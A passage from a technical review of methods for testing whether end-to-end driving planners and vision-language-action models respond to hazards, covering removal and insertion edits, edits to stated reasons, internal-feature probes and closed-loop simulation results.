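Impromptu VLA's plans moved the most, but ST-P3 had a lower unsafe rate and higher compliance. For all seven planners, most of the shift was along the road rather than sideways, so the plans mainly became longer or shorter.

Compliance varied little with the type of hazard. AutoVLA's ranged from 9.6 percent for road-surface hazards to 12.9 percent for lane blockages, and Impromptu VLA's ranged from 17.9 to 20.3 percent. The variation may be small because the scores mostly reflect how far and in which direction a planner usually drives.

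### What the scores leave open

A plan that enters the hazard region is unsafe regardless of the blind plan. The high unsafe rates are therefore direct evidence of failure, provided that the hazard is recognisable, correctly located and avoidable. The main paper does not report how hard the car would have had to brake to avoid the hazard. In Theodoridis and colleagues' NAVSIM cases, braking at 8 m/s² prevented every collision when the car had at least a second's notice, but failed to prevent 22 percent of them when it had half a second.

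The plans that stayed out of the region are harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues measure how far each plan moved from the blind plan, but the main paper doesn't report how often the blind plan would have entered the region, or describe a filter for cases in which it already stayed out. Such cases can be common. When Cercola and colleagues stopped a vehicle ahead of the car in 38 simulated drives, the planner's ordinary path would have missed it in 11. A similar share in *ExceptionDrive* would be enough to account for every plan that stayed out.

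Theodoridis and colleagues fill this gap by scoring both plans against the inserted object:

effect of seeing the hazard = score of the plan with the hazard visible − score of the blind plan

The table gives the share of plans that avoided a standing pedestrian in NAVSIM scenes when the recorded car would have reached the pedestrian in 2 seconds.

| Planner | Blind plan | Pedestrian visible | Effect of seeing the pedestrian |
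|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 43.4% | 52.0% | +8.6 points |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11.1% | 31.4% | +20.4 points |
| AutoVLA | 0.6% | 1.8% | +1.3 points |

Seeing the pedestrian helped Alpamayo 1.5 more than twice as much as it helped Alpamayo 2, although Alpamayo 2 looks much safer in the middle column alone. When Alpamayo 2 could not see the pedestrian, 43 percent of its plans still missed the pedestrian, but many did so only because the plan was faulty. Plans that left the drivable area or hit another road user made up 32 of those 43 percentage points. The unfamiliar NAVSIM cameras may have contributed to this.

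*ExceptionDrive*'s main paper also does not report a control in which the editing model was told to change nothing, so some of the trajectory shift may come from the editing itself. AutoVLA's results are a reason to suspect this. Its plans shifted by 1.97 metres on average in *ExceptionDrive*, but when Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a crossing pedestrian and left the rest of the image untouched, 35 percent of its plans moved by less than 5 centimetres. This comparison is only suggestive, because the datasets and hazards differ and a few large shifts can raise an average.

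The main paper has no baseline that simply brakes or plans a short path. A plan to stay in place would have an unsafe rate of zero, and perfect compliance if the hazard was beyond the required clearance. The two main measures therefore can't detect a tendency to plan short paths, which kept DiffusionDrive away from pedestrians in the removal test.

Without these checks, the results set only an upper limit on how often the planners respond to the hazard. None of the seven avoided it in more than 22 percent of cases, and the share of cases in which they did so because of the hazard may be much lower. The results do not show which planner responds best.

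#### Why the oldest planner came first

ST-P3, from 2022, is the oldest of the seven, and its first place would be surprising if the benchmark measured driving ability. Li and colleagues found that ST-P3's official code used partly incorrect human paths in training and evaluation. In their nuScenes tests, its planned position after 3 seconds was 3.73 metres from the human driver's, compared with 1.33 metres for continuing straight at the current speed. Its three-second collision rate was 8.4 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for VAD. The incorrect paths may have distorted some of these figures, but a planner this inaccurate could miss an inserted hazard by accident, as Alpamayo 2 did when it left the road.

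A more favourable explanation is that ST-P3 may rely more on its cameras, because it receives no ego status and so can't simply continue the car's recorded speed. The unsafe rate of its blind plans would help decide between the two explanations. If that rate was also about 78 percent, seeing the hazard gave no net benefit.

ST-P3's unsafe rate is only 0.8 points below Impromptu VLA's, a gap that could be chance even if all 3,181 cases were independent. Luo and colleagues also report compliance for each family of hazards. Weighting those scores by family size gives 20.1 percent for ST-P3 and 19.8 percent for Impromptu VLA. The overall results, however, give 21.0 percent for ST-P3.

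DrivoR's last place is also hard to interpret. Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) trained it on NAVSIM, so the nuScenes cameras were probably unfamiliar. Their paper, *Driving on Registers*, also describes an optional training target that makes it plan farther by compressing a longer stretch of the human's path into the normal planning time, as if the human had driven faster. If Luo and colleagues tested a version trained this way, its plans would reach more hazards. Longer plan durations could have the same effect, since a car at 8 metres per second covers 24 metres in three seconds and 32 metres in four. Luo and colleagues' main paper does not say whether all planners were scored over the same time.

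### Checking that the inserted object is convincing

A planner may ignore an inserted pedestrian because it doesn't recognise the artificial figure. Theodoridis and colleagues tested this explanation with the 308 frames in which they changed only the car's speed, so that it was approaching a real stationary vehicle. With 1 second or less to the collision, none of the three planners produced a safe plan. With 1.5 seconds, at most 1 percent of their plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² or less would have been enough. With 2 seconds, 23 to 29 percent were safe. The artificial look of the inserted objects therefore can't be the only reason these planners failed.

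They also showed that a planner can pass the insertion test. They briefly trained the planning component of ReCogDrive, which is built on a vision-language model, to brake for inserted objects. Seeing the hazard raised the planner's share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points before this training and by 41.4 points afterwards. The trained planner also braked for inserted animals, which were not in its training images, and its share of safe plans for the real stationary vehicles rose from 6.8 to 54.2 percent, so it had learned to respond to more than editing artifacts. Its NAVSIM score fell only slightly, from 86.2 to 86.0.

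### A student project on the RAP planner

A student project at Carnegie Mellon University used insertion on a smaller scale to test RAP, a planner trained using simple drawings of traffic scenes. Feng and colleagues (2025) reported in *RAP* that the planner ranked first on four benchmarks, including both versions of NAVSIM. The students used Gemini to add jaywalking pedestrians, alone or in groups, to 48 scenes, producing 144 edited images (Carnegie Mellon University, *Method*). A companion page, *Analysis* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2026), gives the results.

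With the speed input at 3 metres per second, RAP planned to stop before the pedestrian in 49 percent of the images, although stopping was physically possible in all of them. At 7.5 metres per second, the share fell to 8 percent. The students don't report how often RAP planned to stop in the same scenes without a pedestrian, so some of these stops may have had another cause.

When they set the input acceleration to −2 m/s², the share at 3 m/s rose to 97 percent. They conclude that RAP can stop but doesn't brake enough in response to the image. But a car that keeps braking at this rate stops after 2.25 metres whether or not anyone is there, so the result is not evidence that RAP responds to the pedestrian.

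The students also added obstacles and measured how far the plan moved, divided by the car's speed. Large debris moved the plan more than small debris. This could be a sensible response, since a car can often drive over small debris, or RAP could be reacting to the larger edited area. RAP sometimes steered around road blockages at low speed, but it didn't respond to them above 7.5 metres per second. Dividing by speed makes the same displacement look smaller in a faster car, but the drop in planned stops for pedestrians also suggests that RAP responds less to hazards at higher speeds.

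Adding stop signs, school-zone signs or speed-limit signs had almost no effect. This is the best-controlled result, because the students compared these edits with one that added no traffic sign. They found no clear difference at any speed, and they attribute this to the training drawings, which leave out traffic signs.

The paper attributes the weak braking to the planner's training data, in which the hardest braking was 4.84 m/s². That limit may explain failures in emergencies, but not in milder cases. A car travelling at 7.5 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² stops in 9.4 metres, so the training data included braking hard enough to stop for any pedestrian farther away than that.

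### What removal and insertion each prove

| Result | Removal | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is safer with the hazard visible | The planner used a real hazard, unless the repainted background caused the difference | The planner can respond to this kind of hazard, unless it responded to traces of the edit |
| The plan is the same | The planner ignored the hazard, or the car's motion or another cue already led to the same plan, or part of the hazard remained | The planner ignored the hazard, or didn't recognise the inserted version, or another cue already required the same plan |

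In a removal test, the hazard appears in an unaltered recording, so a plan that hits the pedestrian is a failure on a real image. In an insertion test, the hazard appears in an edited image, so a collision may partly reflect an unconvincing object. However, an unchanged plan is stronger evidence of a failure to respond in an insertion test, because the car's recorded motion can't already contain the driver's reaction to the hazard. Insertion also lets the tester put the hazard directly in the car's path, where a reaction is necessary.

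The two tests have different weaknesses, so matching results from both are stronger evidence than either result alone. The results match for AutoVLA. Yang and colleagues found that removing pedestrians hardly changed its safety, and Theodoridis and colleagues found that seeing an inserted pedestrian raised its share of safe plans by less than 1 percentage point.

Alpamayo 1.5 had a hazard sensitivity of only 0.01 in the removal test, but seeing an inserted standing pedestrian 2 seconds ahead raised its share of safe plans by 17.6 points on NAVSIM. With half a second's notice, the gain was only 0.1 points. In the removal test, braking in the recorded motion or the contradictory replayed speeds may have hidden part of its response. The inserted pedestrians also stood directly in the car's path, while many of the real ones were near its edge.

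## Comparing the plan with the planner's stated reasons and internal states

A vision-language-action model (VLA) often writes a reason before it plans, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the lane". If its plan is shorter when a pedestrian is present, the image may have shortened the plan directly, or the planner may have written the sentence and then planned to match it. Removing the pedestrian can't distinguish these explanations, because it usually changes the sentence as well. The tester has to vary the image and the sentence independently. The table gives planned distances for three hypothetical planners.

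| The plan depends on | Pedestrian, "slow down" | Pedestrian, "road is clear" | No pedestrian, "slow down" | No pedestrian, "road is clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image | 9 m | 9 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| The sentence | 9 m | 20 m | 9 m | 20 m |
| Neither | 9 m | 9 m | 9 m | 9 m |

The removal test compares only the first and last columns, where the first two planners look identical. The difference between them matters because a planner that follows its written reason can drive unsafely when that reason is wrong. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) judged 150 reasons written by Alpamayo 1.5 and found 50 unreliable, 43 of them because they cited something the images did not support. They chose the scenes for variety, so this one-third share is not the error rate in ordinary driving.

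In some VLAs, the planner's stated reason does not influence its plan. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, describes designs like this, which produce both from the same visual features.

### Editing the written reasons

Manalu and colleagues edited the reasons given by four VLAs while keeping the images, the car's motion and the random seed the same. AutoVLA writes its reasons and its plan as one sequence. Alpamayo 1.5 and its predecessor, Alpamayo-R1, write a one-sentence reason, and a separate diffusion model then generates the path from the language model's internal state. ORION, which was trained in the CARLA simulator, passes its planning stage a list of numbers instead of the text.

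Three of the edits changed the stated decision. One rewrote it, for example by turning a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right. Another negated it with a fixed template, and the third replaced it with a decision from a different scene. Two more edits removed the content, one by deleting the text and the other by replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length.

To allow for reactions to the wording alone, the researchers subtracted the effect of their paraphrase control:

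effect of an edit = displacement after the edit − displacement after the paraphrase

Both displacements are measured from the plan the planner produces after its own unedited reason. The table gives the average effects as percentages of the shift that blanking the cameras caused in the same planner. PhysicalAI-AV is a collection of NVIDIA's recordings.

| Planner and dataset | Rewritten | Negated | Swapped | Deleted | Filler |
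|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 16.6 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.7 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 14.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19.5 | 18.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to a changed decision. Removing the reason a planner normally has gives it an unfamiliar input, much like a black rectangle in an image, so this reaction doesn't show that the reason's content mattered. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the planner decided. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, and AutoVLA's results are compatible with that.

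In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, all three changes of decision moved the plan, while deleting the text hardly did. Rewriting its decisions had an effect of 19.46 percent, the largest of any content edit in any planner. Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasons and plans weak, but for Alpamayo 1.5 this percentage corresponds to an average shift of 0.64 metres, and 2.09 metres at the end of the plan. Two metres can determine whether a car stops before reaching a pedestrian. Subtracting the paraphrase effect may also make these figures too low, for the same reason as subtracting the noise floor.

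### Whether the plan follows the meaning of the text

Displacement doesn't show whether a plan became shorter when the text called for braking. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this by inserting text into ORION and the Alpamayo planners on empty roads in CARLA. As a check, they first reinserted each planner's own text the same way, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments.

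One of ORION's own braking texts shortened the distance ORION planned to travel over 3 seconds by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and a string that only repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. ORION's plan therefore depends on its text, but not on what the text means. Without the shuffled version, ORION would have seemed to be responding to a reason for braking.

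Alpamayo 1.5's plans changed in the direction that the text called for. On an empty city street, text about a pedestrian shortened the planned distance over 2 seconds by 0.35 metres, and text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The braking is gentle, with an extra deceleration of about 0.17 m/s². The effect builds up if the tester inserts the pedestrian text at every step while the car drives, and after 5.9 seconds the car had travelled about 15 metres less than without the text.

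Nguyen and colleagues also tested the case in the second column of the table of invented planners, where the simulated road contains a real obstacle but the text says the road is clear. When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote its own text, it stopped for every obstacle. With the text saying the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four, but it still stopped for a stationary car that filled the lane. The plan thus seems to depend on both the image and the text, with the image overriding the text when the obstacle is large.

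There were few trials, and Alpamayo 1.5 was trained on real recordings, so the simulated images probably weakened the influence of its cameras. Nguyen and colleagues treat the effect sizes as upper limits. The stops without inserted text are also not clear evidence of avoidance, because the planner got stuck in all four trials on one empty suburban route, and its text cited speed bumps and animals that were not there.

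Alpamayo-R1 responded a fifth to a third as strongly as the newer version. Both groups of researchers point to the reinforcement learning that only the newer version received, but Nguyen and colleagues note that it also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison can't show which of these strengthened the link.

### Removing the object that the planner names

Manalu and colleagues then removed the object that each planner had given as its reason, without editing the text. They removed 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, and had the planners generate new reasons and plans. None of the new reasons cited the removed object as present or relevant.

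The plans did not always change when the stated reasons did. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the planned path barely changed.

The paper does not report how far the plans moved after a removal or how often they disagreed with the new reasons. It describes inspecting the outputs and gives examples, which show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

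Even with those figures, the study could not show how often a planner failed to avoid a hazard. The researchers chose each object because the planner named it, not because the blind plan would hit it. If the truck left enough room for the car to pass, the planner was right to keep the same path after the researchers removed the truck, and its mistake was the new reason it gave.

The changed reasons also need a control. Removing an object that the planner did not name should not change the stated reason. If the reason changes just as often after such a removal, the planner may be rewriting its text after any edit. Still, the planner never mentioned the objects it had named once they were removed, which is good evidence that the text responds to the images. A planner that wrote stock phrases for each type of street would sometimes have kept mentioning them.

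Yu and colleagues cite an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj in which altered sensor inputs moved Alpamayo-R1's plan 5.3 times as far when its stated reason also changed. A change in the reason may make a change in the plan more likely, but this ratio doesn't show that the reason moved the plan, because a stronger disturbance of the input can change both.

### Agreement between the stated and the planned direction

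Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited reasons with the plans that followed. In scenes where the reason included a move to the left or right, they checked which side the plan ended on.

| Planner and dataset | Direction agreed | Distance between typical "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | not reported |
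| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

Tossing a coin would give about 77 agreements in 155, with a standard deviation of 6, so 71 is consistent with chance. Yet the text edits changed Alpamayo 1.5's plans more than any other planner's, while swapping in a different decision had almost no effect in AutoVLA. Whether a plan agrees with the text is therefore separate from whether it depends on the text. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left can produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left, without either influencing the other. Nguyen and colleagues found the same contrast in CARLA, where ORION's text matched its acceleration and braking better than Alpamayo 1.5's did, although the meaning of ORION's text had no effect.

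The low agreement for the Alpamayo planners may be partly due to measuring nudges at the plan's endpoint. Their plans last 6.4 seconds, in which a car at 8 metres per second travels 51 metres. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, the road shifts the endpoint sideways by 51² / (2 · 500) = 2.6 metres, more than most nudges around an obstacle. A car can also pass a parked truck and return to the middle of its lane within 6.4 seconds, so its endpoint would show no nudge. Completed nudges could make the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" coincide, but bends alone should not, unless they happen to cancel the nudges.

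A better measure is the largest sideways departure from the lane at any point in the plan. Yu and colleagues built an automatic check that compares the plan with the mapped lane. With four AI models as judges, the check detected plans that contradict their stated reasons with F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.82 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.56 to 0.62 for judges that saw only raw coordinates.

By human judgement, 26 of the 100 plans with reliable reasons did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. So a mismatch is a useful warning sign, but a plan that carries out the stated manoeuvre can also be unsafe.

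Correct answers to questions about hazards are no better as evidence that a planner responds to them. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked ten driving VLAs and three general models which objects affected the car and what would happen if the scene were different. It also had planners produce paths for the altered scenes described in the questions. Accuracy on the questions was statistically unrelated to the accuracy of the paths. Many planners either overreacted to the described change or kept the path for the original scene.

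### Tracing a removal through the planner

Internal measurements can show how far into the network an edit's effect reaches, even in planners that write no reasons. Panda and colleagues compared Alpamayo 1's internal states for the original and edited images at each layer, using one minus the cosine similarity. In the language model, the differences stayed flat for the first 15 of 36 layers. By the last layer, the difference had grown to about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks, but it stayed near zero for cars and bicycles.

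The language model passes its result to the part that generates the path. At this point, Panda and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the last token, which summarises the scene. The median change was only 0.0002. They then split the removals at the median of this change, and again at the median change in the plan's accuracy.

| Pattern | Change at the handoff | Change in accuracy | Share of removals |
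|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | Large | Large | 33.0% |
| Transparent | Small | Small | 33.1% |
| Decoupled | Large | Small | 16.9% |
| Silent | Small | Large | 16.9% |

Splitting at the median puts half of the removals in the "large" group even if every change is tiny, so these shares don't mean that a third of objects influence the plan. If the two measurements were unrelated, each pattern would contain 25 percent of the removals, and the coupled and transparent patterns together would contain 50 percent. They contain 66 percent, so the two changes are only moderately related.

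The accuracy measure, which is the distance between the human driver's path and the closest of several sampled plans, is also a poor guide to how the plan responded. One sample can land close by luck, so Panda and colleagues don't use the closest plan when they measure an object's influence, but their four patterns still rely on it. As with the motion forecasters, this kind of measure can also miss a sideways shift, so the plan may have responded in some of the "decoupled" cases.

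They interpret the silent pattern as influence that reaches the plan without passing through the last token. The design permits this, since Nguyen and colleagues describe the path generator in Alpamayo-R1 as also reading the visual features and the stored state of the text. But random variation would also produce a different path with little change at the handoff. It could also explain the path generator's apparent amplification, which is more than a thousandfold in some silent cases, because dividing an ordinary random change of 0.1 by a handoff change of 0.0001 already gives 1,000. Since the object rankings were so unstable across seeds, the silent cases need to be compared with a noise floor before they can count as evidence of a hidden route.

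### Testing internal features for an effect on braking

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, went further by changing the internal state. They built a planner that uses one front camera and trained a sparse autoencoder on it. This second network rewrites the planner's internal state as a list of 384 features, of which at most 24 are active in any scene. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a red light.

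Researchers edited 615 images while keeping the recorded motion and the route instruction fixed. The edits included 193 green lights turned red, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs. The researchers measured how much the edits changed each of the planner's internal features. Separately, they increased each feature directly and measured how much harder the planner braked.

If the features that respond to a pedestrian also cause braking, a feature's response to the edit should agree with its effect on braking. Among the features that responded most to the three kinds of edit, the two measurements had the same sign in 61 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit explained only about 3 percent of the variation in its effect on braking. Gagvani and colleagues describe the relation as positive but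 moderate, and note that some features respond to the image without affecting braking. In one of their examples, the editor added a clearly visible stop sign, but the plan became only slightly shorter.

The scenes in which a feature is usually active can also be misleading about its effect. The feature with the most reliable effect on braking belongs to a group that is most active when the car is driving fast and straight. Someone who labelled it from those scenes would probably call it a feature for fast driving.

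In a separate test, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images through the planner with each combination of three routes and two motion histories. The route, the motion and their combination accounted for 67 percent of the variation in the features, and the remaining third involved the image. These shares depend on the chosen inputs, since one history was of a stationary car and the other of a car moving at 6 metres per second. Still, they show that the planner combines the image with the car's motion before it plans, so a feature can respond to a pedestrian when the car is moving at one speed but not at another.

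### An encoder that responds more to objects than to weather

In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like the comparison of removal with relighting, but on the planner's internal states. Their planner, also called SparseWAM, compresses each camera image into 16 tokens, where standard image encoders produce hundreds or thousands. They made 400 pairs of images for each of four kinds of edit. Two kinds changed something that matters for the plan, by removing the vehicle ahead or adding a pedestrian to an open road. The other two turned day into night or added heavy rain. Two people inspected every edited image, and the 1.82 percent of first attempts that failed were replaced.

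For each pair, they measured how far the encoder's output *z* moved relative to its length:

S = |z(edited) − z(original)| / |z(original)|

They then divided the average for the two object edits by the average for night and rain.

| Encoder | Tokens | Object edits | Night and rain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseWAM | 16 | 0.736 | 0.520 | 1.41 |
| DINOv2 | 3,936 | 0.297 | 0.692 | 0.43 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 3,024 | 0.189 | 0.551 | 0.34 |
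| Wan2.2 | 756 | 0.206 | 1.061 | 0.19 |

Only SparseWAM's encoder responded more to the objects than to the weather and light. Its training encourages this, because the encoder learned to support planning and predict the safety scores of planned paths.

Part of the gap may come from how the encoders store an image. DINOv2 has a token for each small patch, so removing a car mainly changes the tokens for the patches it covered. If the car covers 5 percent of the patches and each of those tokens changes to an unrelated one of the same length, *S* is √(2 · 0.05) = 0.32. This is close to DINOv2's 0.297, even though the tokens fully reflect the removal. Changing the scene to night changes every patch. SparseWAM has 16 tokens, and each can contain information from the whole image, so removing a small object can change all of them.

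The probe also has no edit that removes an irrelevant object, such as a car parked off the road, so it cannot rule out that the encoder responds strongly to any object, relevant or not. The ratio of 1.41 describes the encoder, not the plan. Running SparseWAM's full planner on the same 1,600 pairs and calculating the ratio for the planned paths would show whether the later stages use what the encoder registers.

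### What an internal change can diagnose

Removing the truck changed Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason, and adding a stop sign changed the internal features of Gagvani and colleagues' planner, but the planned paths hardly changed. If the path stays the same, a pedestrian in the road is in the same danger even if the planner's text or features change. Only the plan can show avoidance, so a change in text or features can't substitute for a gain in clearance.

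When the plan does not change, the internal measurements can help locate the fault. The tester compares the change at each stage with the change caused by a control edit, such as recolouring the pedestrian.

| Last stage that responds to the removal | Possible explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| None | The planner did not register the pedestrian, or the edit failed | Check the edit, then insert a closer or larger pedestrian |
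| Image encoder | Later stages lose or ignore the information | Raise the features that cause braking |
| Written reason | The plan ignores the reason, or another cue requires the same plan | Edit the reason, then remove the other cue |

If raising a braking feature by hand makes the plan shorter, the planning stage can brake, and the fault is in how the pedestrian affects that feature. If no feature the tester raises produces braking, more training on images of pedestrians may not help, because the planning stage can't turn the information into a shorter path.

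The written reason is most useful for finding redundant cues. Suppose the planner first writes that it is stopping for a pedestrian and, after the tester removes the pedestrian, writes that it is stopping for a red light. The unchanged plan may then be correct. The new reason doesn't prove that the light is responsible, since the planner may only be describing it. But the tester can use it to choose which cue to remove before repeating the comparison.

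If the recorded motion includes braking, the path can also stay the same even when the encoder and the stated reason respond correctly, so the tester should repeat the pair at a steady speed. If the plan still doesn't change, although the planner names the pedestrian and nothing else requires a stop, this points to a fault between the reason and the path.

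## Repeating the test while the car keeps driving

A single-frame test scores one plan, but a moving car follows only the start of each plan before the planner makes a new one. In the AlpaSim driving challenge, KE:SAI and its partners ask for ten plans a second. A planner could therefore fail to respond to a pedestrian in one frame and still brake in time half a second later, when the pedestrian is closer and larger in the image. If planners often did this, the fact that the six released planners almost never avoided hazards in the test would be weak evidence of how they drive. Yang and colleagues list the single-frame protocol as a limitation of their test.

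### How long a planner can wait

The table gives the deceleration, in m/s², that a car needs to stop 2 metres short of a pedestrian 12 metres ahead if it holds its speed for a while before braking.

| Delay before braking | Car at 8 m/s | Car at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 s | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 s | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 s | 16.0 | 1.3 |

If braking is limited to about 8 m/s², a car moving at 8 m/s must start braking within 0.75 seconds to stop within this distance. A planner that runs ten times a second makes seven more plans in that time.

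However, the first plan already covers the next 2.5 seconds. At a constant 8 m/s, it is 20 metres long, and the pedestrian stands well within that distance. If the planner were going to brake half a second later, the plan should show the car slowing after half a second and end before the pedestrian. A plan that continues to 20 metres contains no braking, so the car will stop only if a later plan adds it.

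The objection is stronger when the hazard is near or beyond the end of the plan. A pedestrian 30 metres ahead is 10 metres past the end of the same plan, so the planner has no reason to change it yet. At 4 m/s the plan covers only 10 metres. With the pedestrian at 12 metres, the blind plan ends with a clearance of 0.6 metres, so the case counts as needing a reaction. But a planner that waits a full second and then brakes at 1.3 m/s² produces a plan that differs from the blind plan by only about 0.3 metres on average. Yang and colleagues require at least 0.5 metres, so their rule would not count this gentle, adequate stop as a reaction. Some of their replays at 4 m/s could be cases like this.

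Repeated planning can also turn a weak response into a strong one. This happened when Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a pedestrian into Alpamayo 1.5 at every step.

The objection also holds only if the planner is fast. In the tests by Cercola and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 took 2.30 seconds to produce each set of six candidate plans. A simulator can pause while the planner computes, but a real car at 8 m/s would travel about 18 metres in that time. Faster hardware or fewer candidates would shorten the delay.

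### Whether planners react once the hazard is closer

If a planner merely reacts late, its response should become adequate as the hazard gets closer. Theodoridis and colleagues inserted hazards at different distances, so their results show whether this happens. The table shows how seeing a standing pedestrian changes Alpamayo 1.5's plans in scenes from NVIDIA's own dataset. The last column covers only cases in which the car hits the pedestrian under both the blind plan and the plan made with the pedestrian visible.

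| Time until the recorded car would reach the pedestrian | Increase in safe plans | Reduction in impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 35.7 points | 8.8 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 21.6 points | 10.3 km/h |
| 1 s | 5.1 points | 9.1 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 0.2 points | 4.1 km/h |

The planner still reacts with 1 second left, but it rarely brakes hard enough to avoid the pedestrian. The results barely change when the researchers exclude cases in which braking at 8 m/s² would not have been enough. A planner that fails to avoid the pedestrian with 2 seconds left is therefore unlikely to do so with 1 second left. But each test starts with the car at its recorded speed, while in a continuous drive an earlier plan might already have slowed it.

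### Driving through a reconstructed scene

To test a continuous drive, the simulator has to give the planner camera images from positions the recorded car never occupied. One method trains a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns the 3D scene from the recorded images and can render it from new viewpoints. If the reconstruction represents each vehicle separately, the tester can add, move or remove vehicles by editing their 3D boxes.

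The simulation then repeats four steps. It renders the camera images, the planner makes a plan, a controller turns the start of the plan into steering and acceleration, and a model of the car calculates its next position. The next images depend on that position.

*NeuroNCAP* applied this method in 2024 to UniAD and VAD, using 14 nuScenes drives. The researchers removed all moving road users from each scene, then put one vehicle back, on a collision course with the car. The two would collide after about 4 seconds if neither changed speed or steering. The returned vehicle was either stopped in the car's lane, approached head-on after drifting into the lane, or crossed from the side. The researchers ran each scenario 100 times, with small random changes to the vehicle's position, angle and speed.

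The table gives the collision rates. The added avoidance step, described earlier, moves planned positions away from obstacles. UniAD normally includes it, and the researchers added a version to VAD. For comparison, they tested a simple rule that brakes when the planner's own detector finds an object less than 2 seconds ahead of the car.

| Planner | Stationary | Head-on | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
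| UniAD, network only | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| VAD, network only | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| UniAD with avoidance step | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD with avoidance step | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

At 8 m/s, a stationary vehicle 4 seconds away is 32 metres ahead, beyond the end of these planners' 3-second plans, so ignoring it in the first plan would be acceptable. But both networks replanned repeatedly as they approached and still hit it in most runs. Using the same detections, the braking rule avoided it in at least 90 percent of runs, so the planners had detected the vehicle early enough to stop.

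*NeuroNCAP* has no matching runs without the hazard, which matters little when the car collides but makes successes hard to interpret. For example, UniAD's network avoided the crossing vehicle in about a fifth of the side scenarios, but it may have reacted to it or may just have been driving slowly. The renderer also could not reproduce people, so these results do not cover pedestrians.

### The same drive with and without the hazard

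Cercola and colleagues ran the missing comparison on Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open simulator for reconstructed drives. In their first experiment, they placed a stationary vehicle in the car's lane, 40 metres ahead, and compared each run with the same drive without it. Of the 24 drives, 6 ended in a front collision without the added vehicle and 19 with it. During the approach, with the vehicle 8 to 24 metres ahead, the car could have stopped by braking at 1.4 m/s² or less.

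Chance is an unlikely explanation. Thirteen drives changed from no collision to a collision when the vehicle was present, and none changed the other way. If the vehicle had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about once in 4,000 tests. The researchers also repeated the unedited drives and found no comparable change. But the planner had six collisions without the added vehicle, so it already had trouble in some of these scenes.

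A vehicle added to the scene might look unnatural, so the second experiment used a vehicle already driving ahead of the car. In one run that vehicle continued as recorded, and in the other it stopped at a point on its recorded path.

| Scenes | Contacts when the vehicle drives on | Contacts when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 | 0 | 16 (42%) |
| The 24 in which the car had to brake | 0 | 13 (54%) |

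In the 24 scenes, the car slowed by about 2 m/s compared with its control run, so it responded, but often not enough. The researchers then gave the planner's path generator the exact position of the stopped vehicle and steered its plans to end short of it. This prevented all 13 contacts without retraining, so the car had enough room and the generator could produce the necessary braking.

The other three contacts happened in scenes where the car's path in the control run had missed the stopped vehicle's position or never reached it. Random variation could explain them, or the planner's reaction may have moved the car into the vehicle. Either way, one control run doesn't reliably show what the car would do in another control run.

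Together, these experiments answer the replanning objection for Alpamayo 1.5 and stopped vehicles, but not for pedestrians or for the other five planners that Yang and colleagues tested.

A single-frame test can also make a planner look safer than it is. On recorded scenes, VaVAM's plans ran into obstacles much less often than Alpamayo 1.5's. In closed loop, the two planners collided at the same rate in the same scenes, and VaVAM left the drivable area in most runs.

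### What the larger benchmarks compare

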